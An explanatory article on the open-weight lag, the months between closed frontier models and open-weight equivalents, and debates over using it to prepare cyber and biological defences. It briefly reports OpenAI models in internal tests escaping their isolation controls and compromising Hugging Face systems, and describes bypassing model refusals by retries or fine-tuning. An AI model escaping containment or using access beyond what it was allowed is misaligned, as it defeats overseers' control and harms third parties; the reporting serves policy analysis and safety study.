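# The open-weight lag as a time window for AI safety and governance

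## What the open-weight lag is and why it is treated as time

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed AI model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. A model's weights (also called parameters) are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let users reach the model only through a service the developer controls, such as an app or a programming interface. In recent years, closed models have been first to reach the frontier, the highest capability of any model at a given date, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. Many plans for AI safety and governance depend on those months, because during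 them a dangerous new ability exists only in models that their developers control.

"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Lambert's Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers release the training data and code as well as the weights. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) are open-weight. Only the weights matter for the lag, since they are enough to run a model and to retrain it. Running a model may still take powerful hardware. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

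### Why nobody can undo a release

Claude Fable 5, a closed model that the US company Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows how much a developer can do while it holds the weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs), an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, which lets it look for attacks spread over many requests. Selected security organisations get the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both versions following a US government directive.

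All of this works because every request passes through a service that Anthropic controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. It can't monitor copies on other people's servers or ban the people running them. If it later finds a weakness, it can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one stays in circulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, treats this loss of control as permanent. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people can copy and redistribute a released model and run it on private systems beyond anyone's view.

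Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that remains when the weights are released. But a user who has downloaded the weights can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible", though its testers did not need to reverse it in DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused their hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but they got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

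Licences add little control once weights are released. Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military use, but in 2024 Time magazine cited a Reuters report that research institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an old version of Llama to develop a military tool. Meta could not recall the model. Lambert adds that many conditions in such licences have never been tested in court.

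Users of open models value the same permanence. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model that people have built on. Customers who lost Fable 5 overnight in June would probably agree.

### Measuring the lag

For a capability level c, the lag is

L(c) = t_open(c) − t_closed(c)

where t_closed(c) is the date on which a closed model first reaches c, and t_open(c) is the date on which an open-weight model does. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Time. With c set at "as capable as the first GPT-4", then, L(c) was about 16 months. Researchers usually fix c as a score on a test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on 17 benchmarks and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model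 to pass each of a series of scores.

The lag has to be a function of c, because a model can catch up in one skill well before another. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Z.ai's own figures for the model it published in August 2026, which put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but still behind it at exploiting them. L(c) is unknown until an open-weight model reaches c, as with exploitation here, and until then the time elapsed is only a lower bound. An average over levels that open models have already reached leaves out the slow cases, so the 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI may understate the lag. These are about four months on general tests (*Open models lag closed models by 4 months*) and six to seven months for hacking (*Open-weight models*).

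The starting date is harder to fix than the end date, because a closed model exists privately before it is released. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind much of the 2026 debate, is an example. Anthropic judged that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. The lag could be counted from any of three dates. The first is 24 February 2026, when an early version went into internal use, according to the model's system card, a document on its testing and risks. The second is 7 April, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) a restricted release to eleven partner organisations and over 40 others for defensive work. The third is 9 June, when Anthropic made a model in the same class, Fable 5, generally available, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

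GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August. Using that date as the end of the window does not assume that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. The window is 185 days counting from internal use, 143 from the restricted release, and 80 from the general release. The longest window is more than twice the shortest, although the models and test scores are the same.

Which count is right depends on whose time is being measured. In late February only Anthropic could act on what the model could do. The Glasswing partners had been using it for several weeks before the April announcement. A hospital or a water company outside the programme learned of the capability on 7 April and could begin to prepare then, though without access to the model. Little changed for them on 9 June, because Fable 5's classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to the weaker model. The preparation window is the part of the lag that defenders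 can use, from when they learn of a capability until it arrives in open weights. Epoch AI warns that its figures probably understate the true gap whenever closed developers have stronger models that they have not published. A longer gap of that kind gives outsiders no extra time, since they cannot prepare for a capability they have not heard of.

Open-weight developers also blur the end date slightly, because they often offer a new model through their own service for some days before they publish the weights. Until then, the model is in effect closed. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed hardening first. The dates for Kimi K3 come from hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) and Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). For Kimi K3.1 Pro,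 Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) recorded the launch of the service. Moonshot AI promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were out.

| Model | Developer | Type | Earlier step (2026) | Release (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed | Internal use, 24 February | Selected partners, 7 April |
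| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | – | General release, 9 June |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | Subscribers, 13 June | Weights, 16 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Announcement, 16 July | Weights, 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | Announcement, 14 August | Weights, 28 August |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Service, 23 October | Weights, by 5 November |

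### Fixed levels and a moving frontier

How useful the lag is depends on a policy's goal. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target concerns only the most advanced systems at any given time. For example, a government that wants to know how fast AI is progressing can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular level of ability, whichever model has it. Toner's examples are the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage, which would be just as dangerous in a model two years behind the frontier.

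Fixed-capability targets are harder to hold because reproducing a given level of capability gets cheaper over time, even as training the world's best model gets more expensive. Each new frontier model takes more computing power and other inputs. But developers then find ways to reach the same performance with less computation, chips improve, and a latecomer can distil a stronger model instead of discovering everything again. Toner gives no measured rate for this fall in cost, but estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can usually run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

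A simple model makes the consequence plain. Suppose that reaching level c costs C₀ at first and that the cost falls by a factor k every year. After t years it stands at C₀/kᵗ, so a developer with a budget of B can afford it after

t = log(C₀/B) / log k

years. With k = 3, a number chosen only for illustration, an ability that first cost $1 billion comes within reach of a $100 million budget after about two years and of a $1 million budget after a little over six. Every tenfold cut in the budget adds the same two years. Cost alone, in other words, delays people in order of their wealth and stops none of them for good.

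Once a developer that can afford c publishes the weights, everyone behind it in the queue has to pay only to run the model, not to train it. The lag therefore depends on the budget and choices of the best-funded company willing to publish, however little the eventual attacker can spend. Running costs are also lower for the open model, at least in AISI's comparison. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, which came out four months later and performed about as well overall, cost $6.12. These are advertised prices, and they don't measure training costs.

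Toner compares the situation with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Later, they would have to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but if AI does, restrictions on a fixed capability can delay its spread, and the practical question is what people do in the meantime.

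### From staged release to a window

Developers delayed releases for safety before the present lag. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in stages, with smaller versions first and the full model later that year. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes this caution to general uncertainty. He writes that OpenAI did not know what it had or how cheap, plentiful text would affect other systems, and that the model turned out to be harmless. OpenAI controlled both when GPT-2 was built and when the public got the weights, so it could pause between stages to see the effects. No single company controls the open-weight lag, because closed developers determine when it starts and their competitors, many of them in China, determine when it ends.

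By 2024 researchers were describing this unplanned delay as useful. Epoch AI wrote that year that the lag "provides a window for policymakers and AI labs to assess frontier capabilities" before open models have them. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told Time, which covered the report, that regulators could worry less about open models if the gap widened, because anything alarming would appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrowed, they would have to think much harder about open development, where there is no central body to regulate.

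In 2024 the window was seen as time to assess models. AISI now describes it as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed systems act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. Toner calls a similar idea the adaptation buffer. Testing a model can take weeks, but Anthropic said when it launched Project Glasswing that defending the world's computer infrastructure against such a model "might take years". The company also expected such capabilities to spread before long.

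People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with the lag. Some expect dangerous abilities to spread and think governments and companies should use the lag to strengthen whatever those abilities threaten. Sceptics think the delay adds little safety and that plans relying on it expect too much from a few months. Others want to keep closed models ahead and lengthen the delay. Their position is close to Anthropic's statement that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, although that refers to a lead between countries, not a lead of closed models over open ones. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether the lag is shrinking, whether defenders can finish their work within it, which attackers it holds back, and how much closed developers can learn about a capability before it spreads. The rest is about whether extra months help as much against AI systems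 that escape their operators' control as against deliberate misuse, whether rules for closed developers achieve anything if open models follow so soon, and whether anyone can lengthen the delay without unacceptable drawbacks.

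## The case for using the delay to prepare

Toner set out the case for preparation in 2025, in reply to people she largely agrees with. She accepts that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had concluded from similar premises that governments must keep models with these capabilities out of most people's hands indefinitely.

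### Why permanent restriction gets harder

Toner objects that misuse requires a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) collects figures on how fast the cost falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. These figures imply that the cost fell each year by a factor k of about 3.8 for the classifier and 3.2 for GPT-3.

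The causes of the fall point to a similar number. The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together that gives

k = 2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6

These figures are all several years old, and most concern image recognition, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of a model that can hack. But if k stayed at 3 for a decade, a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $1,700 at the end. A government that wanted to keep that capability from everyone would by then have to police ordinary computer owners. Running a model is getting cheaper too. According to *Small models, big threats* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters increasingly run on low-cost hardware, which complicates rules written for models that need far more computing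 power.

Restriction also competes with defence for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors could draw resources away from upgrading cyber infrastructure.

Many advocates of open models argue that governments shouldn't try to restrict them because restriction would be draconian and wouldn't work, and they stop there. Toner replies that the original danger would remain. If AI that could enable a catastrophe is going to spread, society needs some other protection.

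### The adaptation buffer

Her proposal is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can build defences. The buffer for a capability c runs from the first clear forecast of c to its arrival in open weights:

B(c) = t_open(c) − t_forecast(c)

The buffer starts with a forecast, so it can begin before any model has the capability and last longer than the open-weight lag. In 2025 Toner thought a buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited the system card for Deep Research, in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

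Toner wants to change both terms in the formula. Limited efforts to slow the spread of a capability make t_open later, and she values the existing lag because it has the same effect. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two. Better forecasting makes t_forecast earlier, for example through uplift trials, in which a developer measures how much its model helps people with a dangerous task. Forecasting also takes nothing away from ordinary users.

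Toner's examples of how to use the time are deliberately broad. For cybersecurity, they include teaching infrastructure operators about coming attacks, building new frontier capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing a universal flu vaccine. She says she is an expert in neither field and offers the list only as a sketch. Much of this work doesn't require AI, and in *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she added ordinary police work, such as whom the FBI is tracking and how early it detects plots.

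She limits her claim to misuse and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Even for misuse, she admits that the buffer could be too short. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances", she writes. The buffer could be too short even for a single threat if infrastructure operators were very slow to change. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer because the models would already be on people's computers.

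### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) provide a framework for choosing defences. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation therefore covers what society can change other than which capabilities exist and who has them. They compare this to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others limit the damage from the warming that happens anyway.

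Once a capability has spread, someone has to use it, the use has to cause an initial harm, and that harm has to lead to wider damage. Society can intervene before each step. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after a success. A rough formula shows how the three combine:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

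If expected harm is the product of three factors, halving each one cuts the harm to an eighth, so a set of mediocre measures can achieve a lot if they act on different factors.

One of their worked examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. To avoid the attack, governments can cooperate on tracking and prosecuting such groups and get better at detecting intruders before they do damage. To defend against it, operators can use AI to find and patch flaws in their systems and can warn one another about attacks. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, and compensation for those who bear the losses.

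Adaptation helps whichever model attackers use. A hospital's backup generator works just as well if they stole a closed model or bypassed its safeguards. Such failures do occur. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Adaptation also does not restrict legitimate users, whereas removing virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists fighting disease.

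Bernardi and colleagues expect adapting to AI to take deliberate effort. Someone has to assess the risks, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones, check whether they worked, and repeat the process as AI changes. Some organizations have started early. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding vulnerabilities to spread. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and preparations made during the open-weight lag have to work in months. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on poor shared understanding, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination, and they recommend staged release of frontier models to give society more time.

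### Can stronger models do the defending?

Some people think this effort is unnecessary because defenders will always have better AI than attackers, so the frontier is what matters. In the version of this argument Toner describes, GPT-6 defends against hackers who use GPT-5, or scientists use Claude 5 to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4.

The analysis by Pilz and colleagues gives the objection some support. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including those with the largest budgets, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). If the biggest spender is first to reach a dangerous capability X, it may have moved on to a more dangerous capability Y by the time a smaller company can train a model with X. The leader therefore stays ahead as capabilities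 spread, unless performance reaches a ceiling. Even near a ceiling, a rich developer can run many more copies of its model for defence.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for optimism about cybersecurity because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing hardware and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before release. Saxe therefore wants frontier hacking capabilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring for abuse. But Saxe also writes that what matters is who adopts the capabilities, how, and how fast, which is close to Toner's concern.

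She answers that defending with frontier models can work to some extent in some cases, and that it belongs in the buffer strategy as one element. In the podcast interview she called it "quite naive" to assume that all will be well because AI helps defenders more. A disaffected teenager can use a new model soon after its release, while thousands of infrastructure providers have to work through very old code and complicated rules about what gets updated when. Even if AI favours defenders in the long run, she expects a dangerous transition first. She thinks a water plant needs a well-designed tool that staff with little knowledge of AI can use, and that this matters more than what the most advanced model can do.

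In *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 blog post, OpenAI's Greg Brockman describes asking the company's ChatGPT Work agent to check a personal website. The agent found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them. Conditions were easy because Brockman owned the site, could approve every change and had little to lose if it went down for an afternoon. The operator of a water plant has less freedom to experiment.

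In biology, a better model may not be enough even if defenders are perfectly organised. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein predictor might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. Leading developers may also have no commercial reason to build defences, they add, in which case governments would have to pay for them. The objection is therefore strongest for software, but even there the frontier model protects only those who use it.

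### How official bodies took up the idea

Governments were interested in the lag before they treated it as a deadline. In July 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, advised against immediate restrictions on open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, partly by assessing how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading proprietary ones.

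AISI regards the lag as time to prepare, and by July 2026 it estimated the lag at four to seven months for hacking. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also promote using frontier AI to harden systems and detect threats.

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint warning on 22 June that frontier models would transform hacking and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", their leaders wrote. They told organisations to disconnect systems that needn't be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to confine powerful hacking capabilities to benign users. This is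 Uren's inference, since the agencies did not mention open weights. Their advice still fits Toner's approach. The agencies say the measures are not new, and most would have made sense before large language models existed.

OpenAI has also adopted the idea, under the name "defender's window". Its October 2026 proposals to governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describe a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The company sells the tools it wants defenders to use, although Brockman says competitors' products would also work.

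### What the view depends on

People can't prepare for a capability they don't know about, and developers don't always know what their models can do. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman concedes that OpenAI had underestimated the models' real-world hacking ability. Pilz and colleagues expect some dangerous capabilities to become apparent only after a model is widely available, so part of the buffer would pass before anyone knew it had started. They want governments to arrange for leading developers to share information, so that the people who have to act on a company's discovery learn about it.

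The defences also have to be ones that people can build in months, and only some of those on Toner's list qualify. A government can buy masks or organise a recovery drill within AISI's four to seven months, but it can't count on a universal flu vaccine in that time. The view requires enough of the important defences to be ready for the transition to be survivable. They don't all have to be ready on the day the weights come out, since repairing a system a month earlier still makes it safer for that month.

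Finally, someone has to be responsible for the work. The Five Eyes agencies assign it to boards and executives, who can at least decide what their own organisations spend. But some hospitals and water utilities have little money or security staff. In OpenAI's August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask governments to fund such services and ask AI companies to provide access, training and hands-on help. In the same year, a writer for Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, urged the Trump administration to hire more technical staff, build resilience and standardise how it evaluates open models. All of these are requests, which don't by themselves give a small utility the means to patch its systems.

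## The case that the delay buys little safety

Sceptics mostly agree with Toner that dangerous capabilities will spread, but they doubt that a few months' delay makes people much safer. They give four independent reasons. Open models may add little to what attackers already have. An attack may require so much besides a model that a better model would only speed it up. The drawbacks of restricting models may outweigh the benefits of the delay. Defenders may also waste the extra time.

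### Too short, or beside the point

Some sceptics think the lag is too short to help, while others think that even a long one would not matter. Suppose attackers do an amount of harm h₀ each month before an ability reaches open weights, and h₁ each month afterwards. A lag of L months then gives

safety gained = (h₁ − h₀) × L + D(L)

where D(L) is the later harm that people prevent because they finished their defences during the lag.

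People who find the lag too short believe that h₁ is well above h₀, but that the lag, L, is too small for either term to amount to much. Uren, who is in this group, called the debate over Mythos moot in June 2026 because open-weight models were advancing. That argument holds only if open-weight models are not far behind.

People who think that even a long lag wouldn't matter put h₁ close to h₀, so even a large L multiplies a difference near zero. The Washington think tank CEPA, in *the myths of mythos*, comes close to this view for attacks by states. Major powers already hold back from cyberattacks because they fear a larger conflict, and CEPA expects this to continue whatever tools they have. The argument doesn't cover criminals, who don't worry about starting a war. It also stops applying once a war begins, when CEPA expects tools like Mythos to make attacks faster and more extensive.

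Evidence that the lag was growing would answer Uren's worry but have no bearing on CEPA's argument.

### What attackers already have

How dangerous an open model looks depends on what it is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add to the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. To estimate it, an analyst names a threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and defences that would exist without open models, and then assesses how much risk the models add. The analyst must also consider how easily new defences could reduce the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the estimate.

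Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, from spear-phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but that information is also on the internet. Two studies from the time found that models did not significantly improve on internet access for someone planning a biological attack. The six incomplete studies had not shown how much danger open models add, though this doesn't prove that the models are harmless.

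Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers had long had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. But they found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and victims had already suffered clear harm.

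Critics made a similar comparison when Anthropic announced Mythos. Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified set-up. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* described an experiment in which the security expert Stanislav Fort tried eight cheap open-weight models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had cited as evidence of Mythos's skill, and all eight found it.

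If that result were typical of everything Mythos could do, publishing its weights would have given attackers little that they lacked. But attackers must also exploit the flaws they find. According to Blanco (2026), on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, Anthropic also tested whether models could exploit flaws well enough to take full control of a program's execution. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 4%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did, so the newer models showed an ability in this test that the older ones had not.

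People who value the lag can therefore accept the method of Kapoor and colleagues and still dispute their low rating for hacking. Kapoor and colleagues published that rating two years before Mythos. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

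The comparison with closed models has changed as well. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed releases are safer, because users could bypass their safeguards too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious actors can do. They work for Anthropic and were testing its product against a competitor's, but the difference in results is large.

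Marginal risk is also hard to apply when new models come out every few months. Each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if no single comparison looks alarming. If every release made attacks 10% more harmful, ten releases would make them about 2.6 times as harmful. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere. It also warns that a comparison on release day isn't conclusive, partly because users can weaken a model's protections later, and recommends triggers for new evaluations.

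For hacking, the marginal-risk argument would fail if attackers with a new open model clearly outperformed equally skilled attackers who had only older tools and closed models with safeguards. According to the same framework, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models against such baselines, so both sides are partly guessing.

### What else an attack needs

Lambert grants that the new models are very capable but argues that other things limit the damage. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 post in the newsletter Interconnects, he notes that people also called open weights extremely dangerous after GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that both alarms passed. He takes the alarm about Mythos more seriously because vulnerable computer systems are a more tangible problem than the hypothetical risks people discussed in 2023. He even allows that hacking might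 be a red line beyond which releasing weights becomes morally grey.

But besides the weights, an attacker needs software that lets the model operate tools and enough hardware to run it. Lambert guessed that a model with 8 trillion parameters, roughly the size he imagined for Mythos, would need on the order of 100 high-end Nvidia chips, at a cost of about $10,000 a day. Many more people could download such a model than run it. He expected the best attackers to get better tools, but didn't expect every teenager to get the equivalent of a nuclear weapon.

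Hardware is probably the weakest of these bottlenecks, because the cost of running models falls. In September 2026, the blogger jyn (2026) estimated in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that the equipment to run GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper and faster relative of GLM-5.3, would cost $5,000 to $15,000. That one-time cost is about the price of one day on Lambert's imagined cluster. A smaller model may be worse at hacking, though, and jyn's estimate doesn't measure how much worse.

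Other bottlenecks are likely to last longer. An exploit for a web browser is useless until a victim visits a page that contains it. And many attackers don't need new exploits. The security firm TrustedSec, in *mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing*, says that the bigger problem for most organisations is still stolen passwords, phishing, unpatched known flaws and networks that intruders can move around too easily. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* compares AI to better lock cutters for bicycle thieves in a place where many bikes have no lock.

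The bike lock comparison holds for poorly secured systems. But better attack tools do make a difference against well-secured ones, including the browsers and operating systems that billions of people rely on. Models may also take over more of the later steps of an attack. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites significant advances in finding flaws, building exploits and automating attacks, and urges policymakers to treat the trend as a national security risk.

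Lambert's boldest claim, in the essay *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (6 October 2026), was that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, "it seems like the world would have been more or less fine". He thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared in Mythos, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed in the month or more since its weights became public. He accepted that a Mythos leak would have been bad for society and clearly increased incidents, but he thought it would have accelerated existing trends without causing a step change in risk.

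He meant this as one side of a public test. In the passage, which he quotes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he says the leading critics of open weights are effectively making a falsifiable prediction that current open models will cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm of a kind not seen before from AI. He thinks they are "set up to be wrong". One warning he had in mind came from the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

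The same test could also refute Lambert's own forecast. Long failures of power, water or hospital systems caused by attackers using open models would refute it, but a rise in hacking would not, because he predicts one. On 30 October, after a run of serious security incidents, Lambert conceded that he should have been more specific about what he meant by "fine".

The part about April is harder to test, because nobody released Mythos's weights. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If little damage followed GLM-5.3's release, Lambert could say such models were never very dangerous, and Anthropic could say the lag had given defenders time to deal with the worst flaws. Software that nobody in the programme had examined offers a fairer test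 of Lambert's claim. If attackers with open models did little damage there either, the head start probably mattered less than Anthropic believes.

A month is also a short time to judge by. Blanco points out that an attack can happen without anyone attributing it to a particular model, and reports Lambert's own view that the true answer will take years. CEPA expects states to use newly found flaws first to plant hidden code that they can use later. In late October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* (2026) that friendly testers were behind most of the important hacks so far and that the world was living on "borrowed time".

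Lambert still supports the lag, but he disputes how bad things would be without it. In April he called a delay of 6 to 18 months a "total blessing" because it lets people watch the frontier while open models thrive behind it.

### What restriction costs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the marginal-risk paper, think governments should put resilience first, meaning a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They proposed it as one of the main defences against AI risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay that treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet.

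In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, limits people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against releasing a capable model would do all three, so they want a strong justification for it.

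They doubt that such an order would work for long. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, and like Toner they think AI is harder to contain. They put the gap between the frontier and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months, not years". A government that wanted to keep AI contained would have to license new models, restrict open weights, and eventually limit access to closed models too. They ask anyone who favours a first restriction to say where the restrictions would stop.

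History gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. The US government once tried to control encryption software with export rules, proposed back doors and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Fuzzers, which anyone can download, have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match, yet they became standard tools for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions can be rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

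Their alternative resembles Toner's, and includes AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids and rewards for people who report flaws beyond those in tech companies' products. The main difference is that they worry more than she does that governments will rely on restriction and neglect everything else. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could then undo the restriction while society was unprepared. The Stimson Center adds that tight control could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Other critics say that delay hurts defenders more than attackers.

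The argument assumes that restrictions will keep growing and will take effort away from resilience. Neither assumption applies to the existing lag, because using it requires no licensing or emergency powers. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if done well, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Their case is therefore much stronger against using restrictions to lengthen the lag than against preparing during it.

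Defenders of restriction can also question both premises. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once weights are public, but maintains that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Project Glasswing, for example, used restriction to support defence. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that resilience needs lawmakers, agencies and local bodies to work together, which the US federal government is not good at. As recently as November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience the most neglected part of the response. If resilience is slow to arrive, extra months of delay are worth more.

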